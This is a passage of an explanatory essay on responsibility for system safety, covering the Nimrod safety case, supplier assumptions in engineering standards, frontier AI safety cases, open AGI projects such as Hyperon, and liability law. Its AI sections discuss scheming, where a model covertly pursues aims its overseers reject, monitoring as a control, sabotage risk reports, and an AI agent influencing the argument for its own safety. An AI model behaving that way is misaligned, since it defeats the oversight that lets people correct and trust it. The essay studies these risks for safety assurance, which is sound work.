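- The project team put a fairly junior person in charge, involved too few of the people who operated the aircraft and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. In Haddon-Cave's words, it "outsourced its thinking".
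- QinetiQ never clarified its own role, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting and signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

He singled out eight people in these three organisations for significant criticism, and two senior figures who had overseen cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

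BAE Systems knew how much work was unfinished, while the project team had the authority to insist that the company finish it. The team could have learned most of what it needed to know by reading the reports it had paid for.

News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* quotes the Nimrod Review's description of BAE Systems as "a company in denial" throughout the inquiry. The day after the review was published, BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised unreservedly. Two weeks later, its chairman appeared to dismiss the review's conclusions at a public lecture, according to CAAT's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), though CAAT campaigns against the arms trade and is not a neutral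 source.

QinetiQ suspended the two employees the review had criticised and asked a retired High Court judge to oversee an investigation (*Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*, 2009). After his report, the company created the post of Group Safety Director (GovConWire, 2010).

### Whether "home-grown" is enough

Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be "home-grown". According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, he recommended that the regulator and the armed services write them in-house instead of outsourcing them to industry, and that front-line operators and maintainers have a major role. He complained that consultants who might never have seen an aircraft were producing large quantities of paper about it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reproduces his criticisms for its own inspectors, including that operators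 at RAF Kinloss did not know the original Nimrod case existed, and that it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

The minister agreed in principle. "Duty holders", the people formally responsible for operating aircraft safely, would own each case while the aircraft was in service. The ministry would take charge of compiling cases but still rely on manufacturers for design evidence and the initial design safety case.

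The Nimrod case is weak evidence that in-house writing is enough, because the ministry's own team judged H73 tolerable. The team was given an unfinished analysis but had the authority to send it back. Its organisation was trying to cut output costs by 20% in five years. Staff who write a case in-house still need time, skill and enough seniority to delay a project.

### Checking a supplier's assumptions

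A customer cannot write the whole safety case itself if it buys parts whose design it cannot see. Engineering standards therefore require suppliers to state the conditions under which their safety claims hold.

Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, a carmaker that orders a part for a particular vehicle makes a development interface agreement with the supplier. The agreement records which safety activities each company will carry out, what documents they will exchange and who manages safety on each side. The companies can then compare assumptions while the supplier is still designing the part. The agreement should also specify who checks what, and the carmaker normally remains responsible for checking the complete vehicle.

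A supplier may instead design a part, such as a microcontroller, before it has a customer. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier has to guess what a vehicle will require of the part and record those guesses as assumptions. The company that installs the part must then check that each assumption holds in its own vehicle. If one doesn't, somebody has to change the vehicle or the part.

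IEC 61508, a more general standard, requires the supplier of a compliant item to provide a safety manual that describes what the item does, how it can fail and the limits on its use. The integrator has to confirm that its system stays within those limits.

Under EN 50129, a standard used by railway signalling engineers, the safety case for a piece of equipment lists its safety-related application conditions. The safety case for the larger system must show that the system meets each condition, or pass the condition on in its own list. If the invented car were a train, the detector team would list "daylight only". The planner team couldn't meet that condition, so it would pass the condition on to the integrator. The integrator could make the vehicle refuse to run at night, or could pass the condition on to the operator, who would have to schedule only daytime services.

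These arrangements mostly give the final check to the integrator, because the supplier doesn't know where its part will end up. They would have suited the inertial system on Ariane 5, which was reused from a slower rocket without a clear statement of the horizontal speeds it could handle. But a supplier can protect itself by listing more conditions than most customers could meet, so the integrator should read the list before buying the part.

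### A developer's argument in a customer's factory

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that frontier AI developers don't give their customers component safety cases to build on. They explore what this means for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people in car factories and biology laboratories.

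RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. The company already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so its safety team looks only at the risks the agent adds. One of these is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its overseers would reject.

Google DeepMind published a real safety case about scheming in 2025, and Barrett and colleagues tried to use it as a component of RobotCorp's. In it, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm through scheming in any deployment inside Google, because the model was not good enough at acting stealthily or understanding its own situation. Barrett and colleagues found three reasons why RobotCorp could not rely on this argument.

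The most important is that the argument assumed Google's own oversight. RobotCorp can buy the model, but it doesn't get the people and monitoring systems that would catch the model misbehaving at Google. In the notation for interface contracts, Google DeepMind had argued that

$$M \cap A \subseteq G$$

where $M$ is the model's possible behaviour, $A$ the conditions inside Google, including its oversight, and $G$ the absence of severe harm. RobotCorp's factory is outside $A$, so the argument gives it no guarantee, even if every step in it is correct.

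The guarantee was also too weak. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, but RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. An accident costing $500 million would be a disaster for RobotCorp but would not contradict the original claim. Finally, the people who wrote the case and those who reviewed it had both raised doubts about the argument, and nobody had resolved them.

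The researchers could not make a case for deploying the agent throughout RobotCorp, so they restricted it to the product development team, added monitoring of its code and designed the robots to limit the damage if harmful code got through. If Google released a new version of the model, RobotCorp would have to validate it before the agent could merge code again. The researchers still had no evidence that the new controls would work, which left them with the smaller decision of whether to invest in developing the controls further.

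The exercise involved four people playing roles for 12 weeks, so it doesn't show that component safety cases would make real robots safer. It does show how much work falls on a customer that has to start without one. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply three things:

- the conditions under which their safety claims hold, and what the customer must do to meet them
- the ways in which the model can fail or be attacked
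- test results that customers can use to judge how capable an adversary the model could be, tied to an identified version

The first would have helped RobotCorp even if RobotCorp could not have met the conditions. For instance, if Google had specified that a monitor with a known detection rate must examine everything the agent does, RobotCorp would have known immediately what it lacked.

A full component case is harder to supply. A developer could argue that its model is incapable of causing harm even without oversight, but Barrett and colleagues expect this to become impossible for the most capable models. It could instead argue that the model is aligned and therefore harmless anywhere, but they know of no developer that has done so. The customer therefore has to write an argument about controls, using whatever the developer will disclose about the model.

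### Arguments written after training

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued more broadly that safety cases for AI tend to begin too late. They said that most work on these cases explains why a finished model is safe to deploy, usually by reporting that the developer tested it and found no serious problem. In contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. They want developers to start the case before training and update it until they retire the model. For example, the case might explain how a developer changed the training data to limit what the model knows about biological weapons.

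An outside consultant can test a finished model, but only the developer can explain in the safety case why it chose one training method over another. The developer should record its reasons when it makes the choice. The Nimrod safety case shows the risk of waiting, because the people writing it had to analyse modifications that were between about 12 and 32 years old.

The comparison with engines has limits, because a developer usually can't predict everything a change in training data will do to a model. An AI safety case therefore has to rely more on testing, including tests of the model against its published specification.

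Feakins and colleagues are also wary of splitting the argument, and object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of a model's development affect one another. Their objection need not rule out component cases for customers, since they accept that safety cases in other industries include analyses of both components and whole systems. RobotCorp would still need a case for its whole factory, with the developer's component case as an input. The danger is that a customer might treat the component case as sufficient.

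### How small doubts add up

It matters who judges the argument because a small bias in judging each part can have a large effect on the whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. It had only seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts are independent and a reader has confidence $p$ in each, then 95% confidence in the whole requires

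$$p^7 = 0.95, \qquad p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

or 99.3% confidence in every part. A real safety case has many more parts. With 70 of them, each would need about 99.93%.

Suppose a developer's staff are 99.3% confident in each of the seven parts but should be only 98% confident. That error would be hard to notice in any single judgement. But over all seven parts, they would put the chance that the argument is wrong somewhere at about 5% ($1 - 0.993^7$), when it should be about 13% ($1 - 0.98^7$).

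A developer can reduce this problem by supporting a claim with several different arguments, so that the claim still has support if one of them fails. The arguments have to differ in substance, though. In Google DeepMind's case, the claims about stealth and situational awareness both relied on the same testing method, so a flaw in that method could undermine both.

The 2025 study recommends giving people from outside the developer the explicit goal of finding flaws. It also proposes using language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but models that share a misunderstanding could give the same wrong number every time. The study found that it was difficult to put credible numbers on confidence, and that the main benefit of trying was improving the argument.

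### Published cases and their reviewers

Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and Anthropic include safety cases in their safety policies. Google DeepMind's 2025 scheming case is a published example of the full format. It lists some of its own weaknesses, and a team led by one of the RobotCorp researchers found it unsound in a later published review.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a comparable document, a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its interests. An internal team and METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, both reviewed it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic published the safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema criticised.

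These documents and reviews show that outsiders can find real weaknesses when a developer publishes its reasoning. But criticism that arrives after a release can affect only later decisions. A reviewer who is chosen by the developer and sees only what it shares may also lack the managerial independence that IEEE 1012 requires of a software checker. Because the documents support the developers' own decisions, a company like RobotCorp would still have to work out which parts apply to it.

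### Writing, challenging and owning the case

Kelly (2011), a safety engineer at the University of York whose list of safety-case "traps" Haddon-Cave recommended, points out that developers know more about their products than regulators do. But developers have reasons to reach a favourable conclusion, and BAE Systems used its knowledge to hide the state of its work. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent, but this provided no safeguard because it didn't read the reports.

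It makes sense for different people to write, challenge and own the safety case. The developer should write the parts that depend on how it built the model, because nobody else can. Outsiders should challenge those parts before release, with enough access to check them. The case for the whole system should belong to whoever can stop using the system, such as the ministry for the Nimrod or RobotCorp for its robots. A developer that uses its own model internally is both builder and owner, so outside challenge matters even more.

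The owner also has to understand the case well enough to reject it. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them, and that an AI agent inside a company could influence the argument for its own safety. They propose that the decision-maker produce a personal statement of understanding. The decision-maker would have to explain the argument, reason with it, challenge and revise it, and predict what would happen in new situations. The decision-maker would also list what they did not understand and say whether it mattered.

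This proposal aims to prevent the failure in the Nimrod project team, where people approved reports they had not read properly. But the researchers designed the tests without trying them on anyone, so it is unclear how well they would work. It is also unclear how much a chief executive needs to understand personally. RobotCorp's chief executive might rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of them checks only that the person below is confident, the chief executive's signature provides very little assurance.

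Ownership can also become unclear when the case changes hands. Three years after the Nimrod review, the MAA External Audit Panel found that the ministry might still need to clarify who owned a safety case at the design stage and who owned it in operation. AI developers and their customers will face this question often, because a model can change every few months. They should specify in their contract who tells the customer about a new version and who decides whether the robots keep running until somebody has checked it.

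## Can open collaborative AGI projects assign responsibility for behaviour?

Some open collaborative projects aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Contributors to open projects often have no contract with one another, whereas a factory that buys an AI model can specify in a contract who checks each new version. Whoever writes an open project's design may also have no power to make anyone follow it. If one of these AGI projects produced a system that did something harmful, it might be hard to find anyone whose job it had been to prevent it.

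*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries. About half published open-source code, and most were not active on safety. The true number of projects was probably higher, because the survey used only public information and searched mainly in English. Open projects have since attracted more money, including a $42 million programme of grants and investments that a nonprofit launched in June 2026 for people building AGI in the open (Turner, 2026, *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*).

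### From research papers to a program

Goertzel, an AI researcher, co-founded the open-source AGI project OpenCog in 2008. Its successor, Hyperon, is mostly a new design built on similar ideas about the mind. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) name Alexey Potapov, André Senna and Matt Iklé as major co-creators. They also warn that the author list doesn't show who created Hyperon, since some co-authors were only peripherally involved and some major contributors are missing. An outsider would have to look elsewhere to find out who made a particular design decision.

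Goertzel's books from the 1990s sketched AI designs, but Goertzel and colleagues say that nobody could have implemented them without making many other difficult decisions. The programmers who turn such a design into code are therefore partly its designers, like the training team that had to decide what counted as flattery.

AI agents now do some of this work. At the AGI-26 conference in 2026, many people told Goertzel that they had asked groups of agents to download research papers, including his, and combine them into an AGI. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel doubts this will work in one step. A component that works in a small test usually needs a lot of adjustment before it works at full scale, and he thinks adjusting dozens of components at once is intractable. He would add one mechanism at a time, test it, and keep or reject it.

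He also says that there is no single correct way to build a mind from a given set of papers, and he welcomes parallel versions. This is sensible for research, but it separates the specification's author from the implementer even more than a supplier contract does. A paper's author may never learn that somebody's agents have implemented it.

### One language with several definitions

Hyperon does have one part that people can specify exactly, a programming language called MeTTa. A MeTTa program stores facts and rules in a shared knowledge base and asks questions of it:

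```
(= (coin) heads)
(= (coin) tails)
!(coin)
```

The first two lines store rules, and the third evaluates `(coin)`. Both rules match, so the interpreter, the program that runs MeTTa code, returns both `heads` and `tails`. Anyone who writes an interpreter has to settle questions that rarely come up in ordinary programming languages, such as what happens when a program adds a fact that is already there.

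Hyperon's developers have defined its language, Meta Type Talk, at least three times. In October 2021, Goertzel announced a short description of the language (*Meta Type Talk (Hyperon) language description online*, 2021) and later credited the description to "Alexey" (*MeTTa, multigraph rewriting, (infinity,1)-topos etc*, 2021). *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting* (2021) calls this first specification semi-formal.

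*Meta-MeTTa* (Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues, 2023) then gave mathematical rules for how a MeTTa program moves from one state to the next, so that developers would know what counts as a correct implementation. Several teams could write interpreters and prove that each one followed the rules, and MeTTa would survive the failure of any single team.

The third definition, TrueAGI's *MeTTa language specification*, works in the opposite direction, describing the language as one interpreter, Hyperon Experimental, implements it. It defines whitespace as any character that a certain function in the Rust programming language recognises as whitespace. It also allows a symbol to begin with an exclamation mark, which TrueAGI describes as a leftover from how the interpreter's code evolved rather than a strong requirement.

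This kind of specification is useful to someone who wants to copy the interpreter, but it is a poor standard for judging it, because a faithful description includes anything the interpreter does by accident. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes this problem in eFLINT, a language for writing down legal and other norms. The developers let an interpreter define the language, then found that some of its behaviour came from the way the code was organised and not from anyone's conscious choice. That discovery led them to start work on a formal definition.

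### When the interpreters disagree

According to Hyperon's forum, Hyperon Experimental is the reference implementation of MeTTa, but its developers wrote it partly to experiment with the language itself. The forum also lists PeTTa, which translates MeTTa into Prolog, and MeTTa Morph, which deliberately supports only part of MeTTa. Hammer, who designed PeTTa, says in *MeTTa language transpiler* that it is on average at least 500 times faster than Hyperon Experimental. Users therefore have a strong reason to choose PeTTa even if its answers differ from those of the reference implementation.

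Two sets of tests are meant to keep the interpreters consistent. *metta testsuite* is a shared set for Hyperon Experimental, MeTTaLog (another interpreter) and MORK, a fast engine for Hyperon's knowledge base. Hyperon also has a set of 270 checks, which a developer called MesTTo used to test an interpreter written in TypeScript, a language for web programs. According to MesTTo's *MeTTa TS*, the interpreter passes all 270.

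Even so, MesTTo found a program on which PeTTa, Hyperon Experimental and MeTTa TS each gave a different result. PeTTa's expected answer was a count of 1,063,919, while Hyperon Experimental returned nothing. MesTTo attributes PeTTa's number to the way Prolog searches for answers and discards duplicate facts, which is not how MeTTa's core is supposed to work.

MesTTo may well be right. LeaTTa, a version of MeTTa's rules that a proof checker has verified, agrees with Hyperon Experimental. But LeaTTa follows one fixed version of Hyperon Experimental, so this agreement may show only that LeaTTa's developers copied it accurately. It can't show that Hyperon Experimental does what MeTTa's designers intended. Official backing doesn't settle the matter either, because TrueAGI hosts both PeTTa's code and the specification based on Hyperon Experimental.

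The instructions for *metta testsuite* tell people to report a suspected interpreter fault to that interpreter's developers and a suspected test fault to the test maintainers, but they don't name anyone who can decide which is at fault. In this case, MesTTo excluded the program from a speed comparison with PeTTa, which was fair to both interpreters but left users with three answers.

### Projects where independent implementations work

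Meredith and colleagues hoped that MeTTa would follow the example of Ethereum, a network whose computers keep a shared record of transactions. Ethereum and the internet both rely on separate teams to implement a common specification, and this arrangement has worked fairly well for both.

Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write many of the internet's technical standards. *The Internet Standards Process* (Scott Bradner, 1996) required at least two independent implementations to work together before a proposed standard could advance to the next level. The IETF first had to remove any feature that nobody had shown working in two of them. In 2011 the IETF simplified the levels but kept a similar requirement for the highest one. Most standards are used without ever reaching that level.

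The rule gives the specification's author a reason to care about implementers, because a feature that only its author can build will be dropped. Someone who disagrees with a decision can also appeal it through a known series of bodies. But the IETF does not certify products, so a company that sells a faulty router is still responsible for it.

Ethereum's computers have to agree more closely, since each must calculate the same result from the same transactions. Its developers maintain a specification that is a working program and use it to generate tests. Separate teams write the clients, the programs people run to take part in the network.

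In February 2025, an upgrade tested this arrangement on Holesky, a public test network whose currency had no value. Three of the main clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for the contract that receives deposits, so they accepted a block of transactions that two other clients, Reth and Erigon, rejected. Most of the network followed the invalid block, and Holesky took about two weeks to return to normal.

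As with the interceptor programs, separate teams had made the same mistake, and a majority vote would have produced the wrong answer. Nobody had to argue for long about who was right, because the correct address was on record. The three teams knew they were responsible for fixing the fault. Developers later proposed a standard command for comparing clients' settings before an upgrade.

| | Internet standards | Ethereum | MeTTa | Hyperon as an AGI |
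|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A published standard | A specification that runs as a program | Several, of different kinds | Research papers and design documents |
| Main check | Whether implementations work together | Tests generated from the specification | Shared tests and a reference interpreter | Tests that Goertzel's team is still designing |
| Cost of disagreeing | Products can't communicate | The network splits, and operators can lose money | Programs give different answers | Unclear, since versions are free to differ |

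Despite the disagreement over PeTTa, MeTTa resembles Ethereum in having a formal definition, tests and several teams of implementers. But those teams are under no pressure to agree, because someone who runs PeTTa loses nothing when Hyperon Experimental gives a different answer. A named group with authority to settle disputes would help, and Hyperon could appoint one without any new research.

### No agreed oracle for the behaviour of an AGI

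Even if every interpreter agreed on every program, an AGI written in MeTTa might not behave as intended, because a perfect interpreter would run a harmful program exactly as written. In the earlier notation, the interpreter is part of the machine $M$, and the AGI is the program $P$.

To judge the program, someone needs a way to tell whether its behaviour is correct. After AGI-26, Goertzel acknowledged that his team did not yet have the set of cognitive tests that his step-by-step method required. The team has since outlined ten test environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a simulated society. Goertzel doesn't want a single AGI score. The tests would measure many things, including learning, cost and how well the system respects limits on its permissions.

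He describes a useful way to locate a fault. If an agent gets lost in the maze, the testers give it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, its own map was the problem, and if it still gets lost, its planning was. This would help to establish which team's component caused a failure. But the test depends on the maze having a correct map. People disagree about what a perfect set of values would be, so nobody can give an agent one and see whether its behaviour improves.

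Combinations of components cause further trouble. To separate the effects of three mechanisms, Goertzel suggests testing every combination, from none of them to all three, which takes $2^3 = 8$ versions. He also imagines a system in which performance jumps only once 20 mechanisms work together. Testing every combination of 20 would take

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

versions. Adding one mechanism at a time needs far fewer, and Goertzel expects most useful mechanisms to show some benefit on their own. However, a harmful behaviour could also appear only when the twentieth mechanism arrives. The test would then point to the twentieth team, even though the behaviour depended equally on the other 19. The ambulance service's supplier was in a similar position when its correction made the predictions worse.

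Goertzel would let the people running each group of agents choose its values. Many such groups would exchange code and advice, and their values would blend into those of a larger network. He thinks this would fairly reflect human diversity. It also means nobody would specify how the network should behave until it was already running. If it then harmed someone, the people running each group could truthfully say the harm did not come from the values they had chosen.

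People don't yet agree on how to recognise an AGI, let alone how it should behave. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that executives at NVIDIA and OpenAI gave no definition, test or threshold when they suggested in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI.

Hyperon is still at an early stage. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, released an alpha version of Hyperon and an early developers' version of a blockchain called ASI:Chain. When Sandra (2025) asked on the project's forum whether Hyperon could run on that blockchain, the first answer was "not yet". The blockchain was still in its developers' version when Goertzel wrote his article after AGI-26.

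The ASI Alliance says that ASI:Chain's records make clear who changed what, when and why. This would help an investigator establish causal responsibility, but to judge whether a change was wrong, the investigator would also need a statement of what the system was supposed to do.

### A plan to make the oracle mathematical

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to supply such a statement in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its director, David Dalrymple, had set out the approach with Joar Skalse and others in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

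- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system will stay within the specification if the world model is right

For example, an AI system might help balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. The world model would describe power stations, cables and changes in demand. The specification might limit the probability of a blackout. The verifier would reject any control program without a valid proof that it kept to the limit.

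Unlike a specification in Jackson and Zave's sense, this one describes effects in the world, so it is closer to what they called a requirement. With $W$ for the world model, $P$ for the control program and $R$ for the limit on blackouts, the verifier checks that

$$W, P \vdash R$$

It doesn't matter who wrote the program $P$, or whether an AI did, so responsibility for a blackout becomes easier to trace. If the proof was valid, the fault lies in the world model $W$, in the limit, or in equipment that did not run $P$ as the proof assumed. However, a valid proof doesn't show that $W$ is true.

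ARIA planned to divide the work. Some teams would develop the mathematics and software for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. A new organisation with £18 million in funding would develop the machine learning, and other teams would apply the results to problems in industry. ARIA also set aside money for research on how groups should decide what a specification permits and when to deploy a system, which few engineering plans treat as a separate job.

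ARIA has since given up the separate machine-learning organisation, because general-purpose models improved at mathematics and programming faster than it had expected. It concentrated instead on broader tools for specification and proof. The change makes sense because a proof checker can accept a proof from any company's model, but it also makes the programme rely more on AI systems whose makers have no part in writing the specification.

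The approach suits a power grid better than an AGI because engineers already have good models of grids and broadly agree that blackouts are bad. A system meant to pursue any goal in any setting would need a much broader world model, including how people would react to the system.

### What outsiders can inspect

Trained models pose a different problem for open projects, because publishing a model's weights doesn't explain its behaviour. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers with working groups on matters such as data, training, evaluation and law, released its language model BLOOM in 2022. Besides the weights, it published the training code, records of the training run, an account of where the training text came from and an ethical charter. Rights and privacy concerns limited access to some of the text.

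An outsider can therefore find out how the groups made many of their decisions, which is rarely possible for a commercial model. But the records don't give anyone a continuing duty to correct BLOOM. The licence mostly places duties on users, who may not, for example, use the model to give medical advice. BigScience planned the collaboration to last about a year. If BLOOM gives a dangerous answer now, an investigator can study the model in detail but can't return it to its makers for correction.

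In decentralised training, independent contributors supply the computers as well as the ideas. The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way in 2025. Contributors around the world ran copies of the model to answer mathematics and programming problems. Software scored the answers, and Prime Intellect used them to update the model.

A dishonest contributor could have saved money by running a cheaper model instead. To prevent this, each contributor also sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations, and Prime Intellect's machines repeated some of the calculations to see whether the results matched. This lets a project accept work from strangers without trusting them.

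The check works very well for the contributor's task because it shows that the right model produced the answer. It doesn't show that the right answers were rewarded or that the finished model behaves well outside mathematics and programming. Prime Intellect published its model, code and training problems, but it started from a model whose weights Alibaba had released without the training data. An outsider can inspect everything Prime Intellect did and still be unable to trace a behaviour that INTELLECT-2 inherited from Alibaba's model.

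### Permission to inspect and the duty to do it

Goertzel has long argued that openness makes AGI safer, and his page on the subject recommends *Open Source AI*, a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard argued that an open design process would discourage corruption, let many people look for errors and encourage political cooperation. Goertzel added a commercial reason more recently in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*. He expects governments and regulated industries to hesitate before relying on an AGI they can't audit. He also writes that nobody should trust any one party, including him, with the first human-level AGI.

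The disagreement between MeTTa interpreters is modest evidence in favour of open projects. MesTTo could compare three interpreters and publish the results without anyone's permission. With a closed system, an outsider might have noticed a strange answer but could not have traced it to how one program handled duplicate facts.

However, Bovens's point about transparency applies here too. Permission to inspect a system gives nobody a duty to do it, and increasing the number of people who could may not help. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that $n$ people could each inspect a program at a cost $c$, and that all of them gain $b$ if at least one does. They can't coordinate, and each decides not to inspect with the same probability $q$. In equilibrium, inspecting must be worth exactly as much as leaving it to the others:

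$$b - c = b\,(1 - q^{\,n-1})$$

It follows that $q^{\,n-1} = c/b$, so the probability that nobody inspects the program is

$$q^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If the effort of inspection is a fifth of its benefit to each person, two people will both skip it 4% of the time. Ten people will all skip it about 17% of the time, and the rate approaches 20% as the group grows. Each extra person makes the others more confident that somebody else will inspect.

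Real inspectors are not identical, and a company that depends heavily on a program has more reason to check it than a hobbyist does. But the same thing can happen to important software. OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts a large share of web traffic. In 2014 researchers disclosed a bug in it called Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for two years, and many rich companies relied on OpenSSL. Afterwards, the Linux Foundation and several of those companies paid people to work on it, which made specific people responsible for inspecting the code.

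Responsibility is harder to assign when an inspector finds a fault but can't get anyone to accept that it is one. Heartbleed was plainly a bug, because no one wanted a server to reveal its passwords. When inspectors object to an AGI's behaviour, its developers may reply that they intended it, and without a specification the inspectors can't show otherwise. Open code also lets anyone who disagrees with a safety decision copy the code and undo that decision. Fitzgerald and colleagues list worldwide access to open code as a challenge for policymakers.

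Goertzel's plan for OpenBGI would solve part of this problem by giving outsiders an organisation to question. A foundation would permanently control the project's mission and open-source research code, and a separate company would do the commercial work. The foundation could also pay reviewers, decide which MeTTa interpreter is correct when interpreters give different results, and publish a behaviour specification for the systems it releases. It could not take responsibility for every modified copy, so anyone running one would have to state which version they started from, what they changed and how to reach them.

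## Whom does the law hold responsible, the specifier or the builder?

If the people who specified a system and the people who built it never agreed who would answer for its failures, a court may have to decide. Judges faced this problem long before AI. A case about a dry dock produced a rule for disputes between a customer and a builder, and a case about a helicopter produced a rule for claims by people the product injured.

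### A dam that was not on the plans

The rule for customers and builders comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. A sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans prescribed the dimensions, material and location of a replacement section. Spearin built the section as prescribed, and the government accepted it.

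About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. The new section burst and flooded the excavation. A connecting sewer outside Spearin's work area contained a dam that diverted most of its water into the section he had built. The dam was not on any plan, and neither side had known about it. But government officials knew the sewers had overflowed before, and they had not told Spearin.

Spearin refused to go on unless the government made the sewers safe or accepted responsibility for the danger. Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. After 15 months of investigation and correspondence, the government annulled the contract and ended up owing Spearin $141,180.86.

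The Court held that by prescribing the sewer in detail, the government had implicitly warranted that a sewer built that way would be adequate. The contract also required Spearin to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until completion. Justice Brandeis wrote that these general clauses did not cancel the warranty, because a duty to check plans does not include judging whether they will achieve their purpose.

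In Jackson and Zave's terms, Spearin met the specification, and the dock flooded because a domain assumption was false. The Court held the specification's author responsible for that assumption. The ruling gives customers a good reason to investigate the site and share what they know before telling a builder exactly what to do.

The warranty covers only what the customer prescribes. Brandeis noted that Spearin might have borne the risk that the sewer was inadequate if the contract had not required him to move it. Federal courts have since limited the warranty to design specifications, in which the customer prescribes how to make something. In a performance specification, the customer states a result and leaves the method to the builder, who bears the risk of choosing a bad one. A builder who knew that the plans were defective and kept quiet also generally loses the warranty.

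Most specifications for trained models are performance specifications. "The assistant must not flatter users" specifies a result, so under this rule a company hired to train the assistant would bear the risk of not achieving it. If the customer also supplied the training answers, it would have prescribed part of the method, and the company could argue that the customer had warranted those answers. This extends a rule about construction to model training, and a court might not accept it.

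### An escape hatch and an air conditioner

*Spearin* concerns two parties to a contract and gives no help to anyone else the product hurts. David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter copilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast. The representative of his estate sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, over the design of the copilot's escape hatch. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the justices recognised a defence for companies that build military equipment to the government's specifications. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, in *Fontalvo v. Sikorsky Aircraft Corp* (2013), restated what the contractor must show:

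- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't

The first two conditions ensure that a government official, and not only the contractor, considered the disputed feature. Without the third, a contractor could hide a danger to avoid the risk of losing the order and still keep the defence.

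Justice Scalia's opinion gives the example of the government ordering an air conditioner and specifying only its cooling capacity. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still give the government what it ordered, so it has no excuse for leaving the feature out.

Washington Group International, a contractor for the Army Corps of Engineers in New Orleans, lost the defence because the specifications for its work were not reasonably precise. The plaintiffs claimed that its work contributed to flooding during Hurricane Katrina. A trial judge accepted the defence, but the Fifth Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. The appeal did not settle whether the company had caused the flooding.

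*Boyle* rests on the federal government's interest in choosing its own equipment, so a private customer can't give its supplier the same protection by approving a specification. Under *Boyle*, a supplier must also report the dangers it knows about, but it gains nothing by looking for more. An AI supplier that barely tests its model may therefore have fewer faults to report than one that tests thoroughly, and may still be able to use the defence.

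### What an injured person can claim in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI software, counts as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

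A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. It can therefore pass every check against its specification and still be defective, much as a system can pass verification and fail validation.

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The component maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the finished product's design or to the manufacturer's instructions. This defence resembles the rule in *Spearin*, except that the component maker can use it against the injured person as well as against its customer. The defence would not easily have covered the alert that Collins supplied in July 2015, because Boeing had most recently told Collins that the alert should not depend on the optional indicator.

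If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. If a court awards €300,000 against two companies and one is bankrupt, the other must pay all of it and then try to recover a share from the bankrupt company. The injured person therefore avoids the problem of many hands, because they don't have to work out how much each company contributed to the damage.

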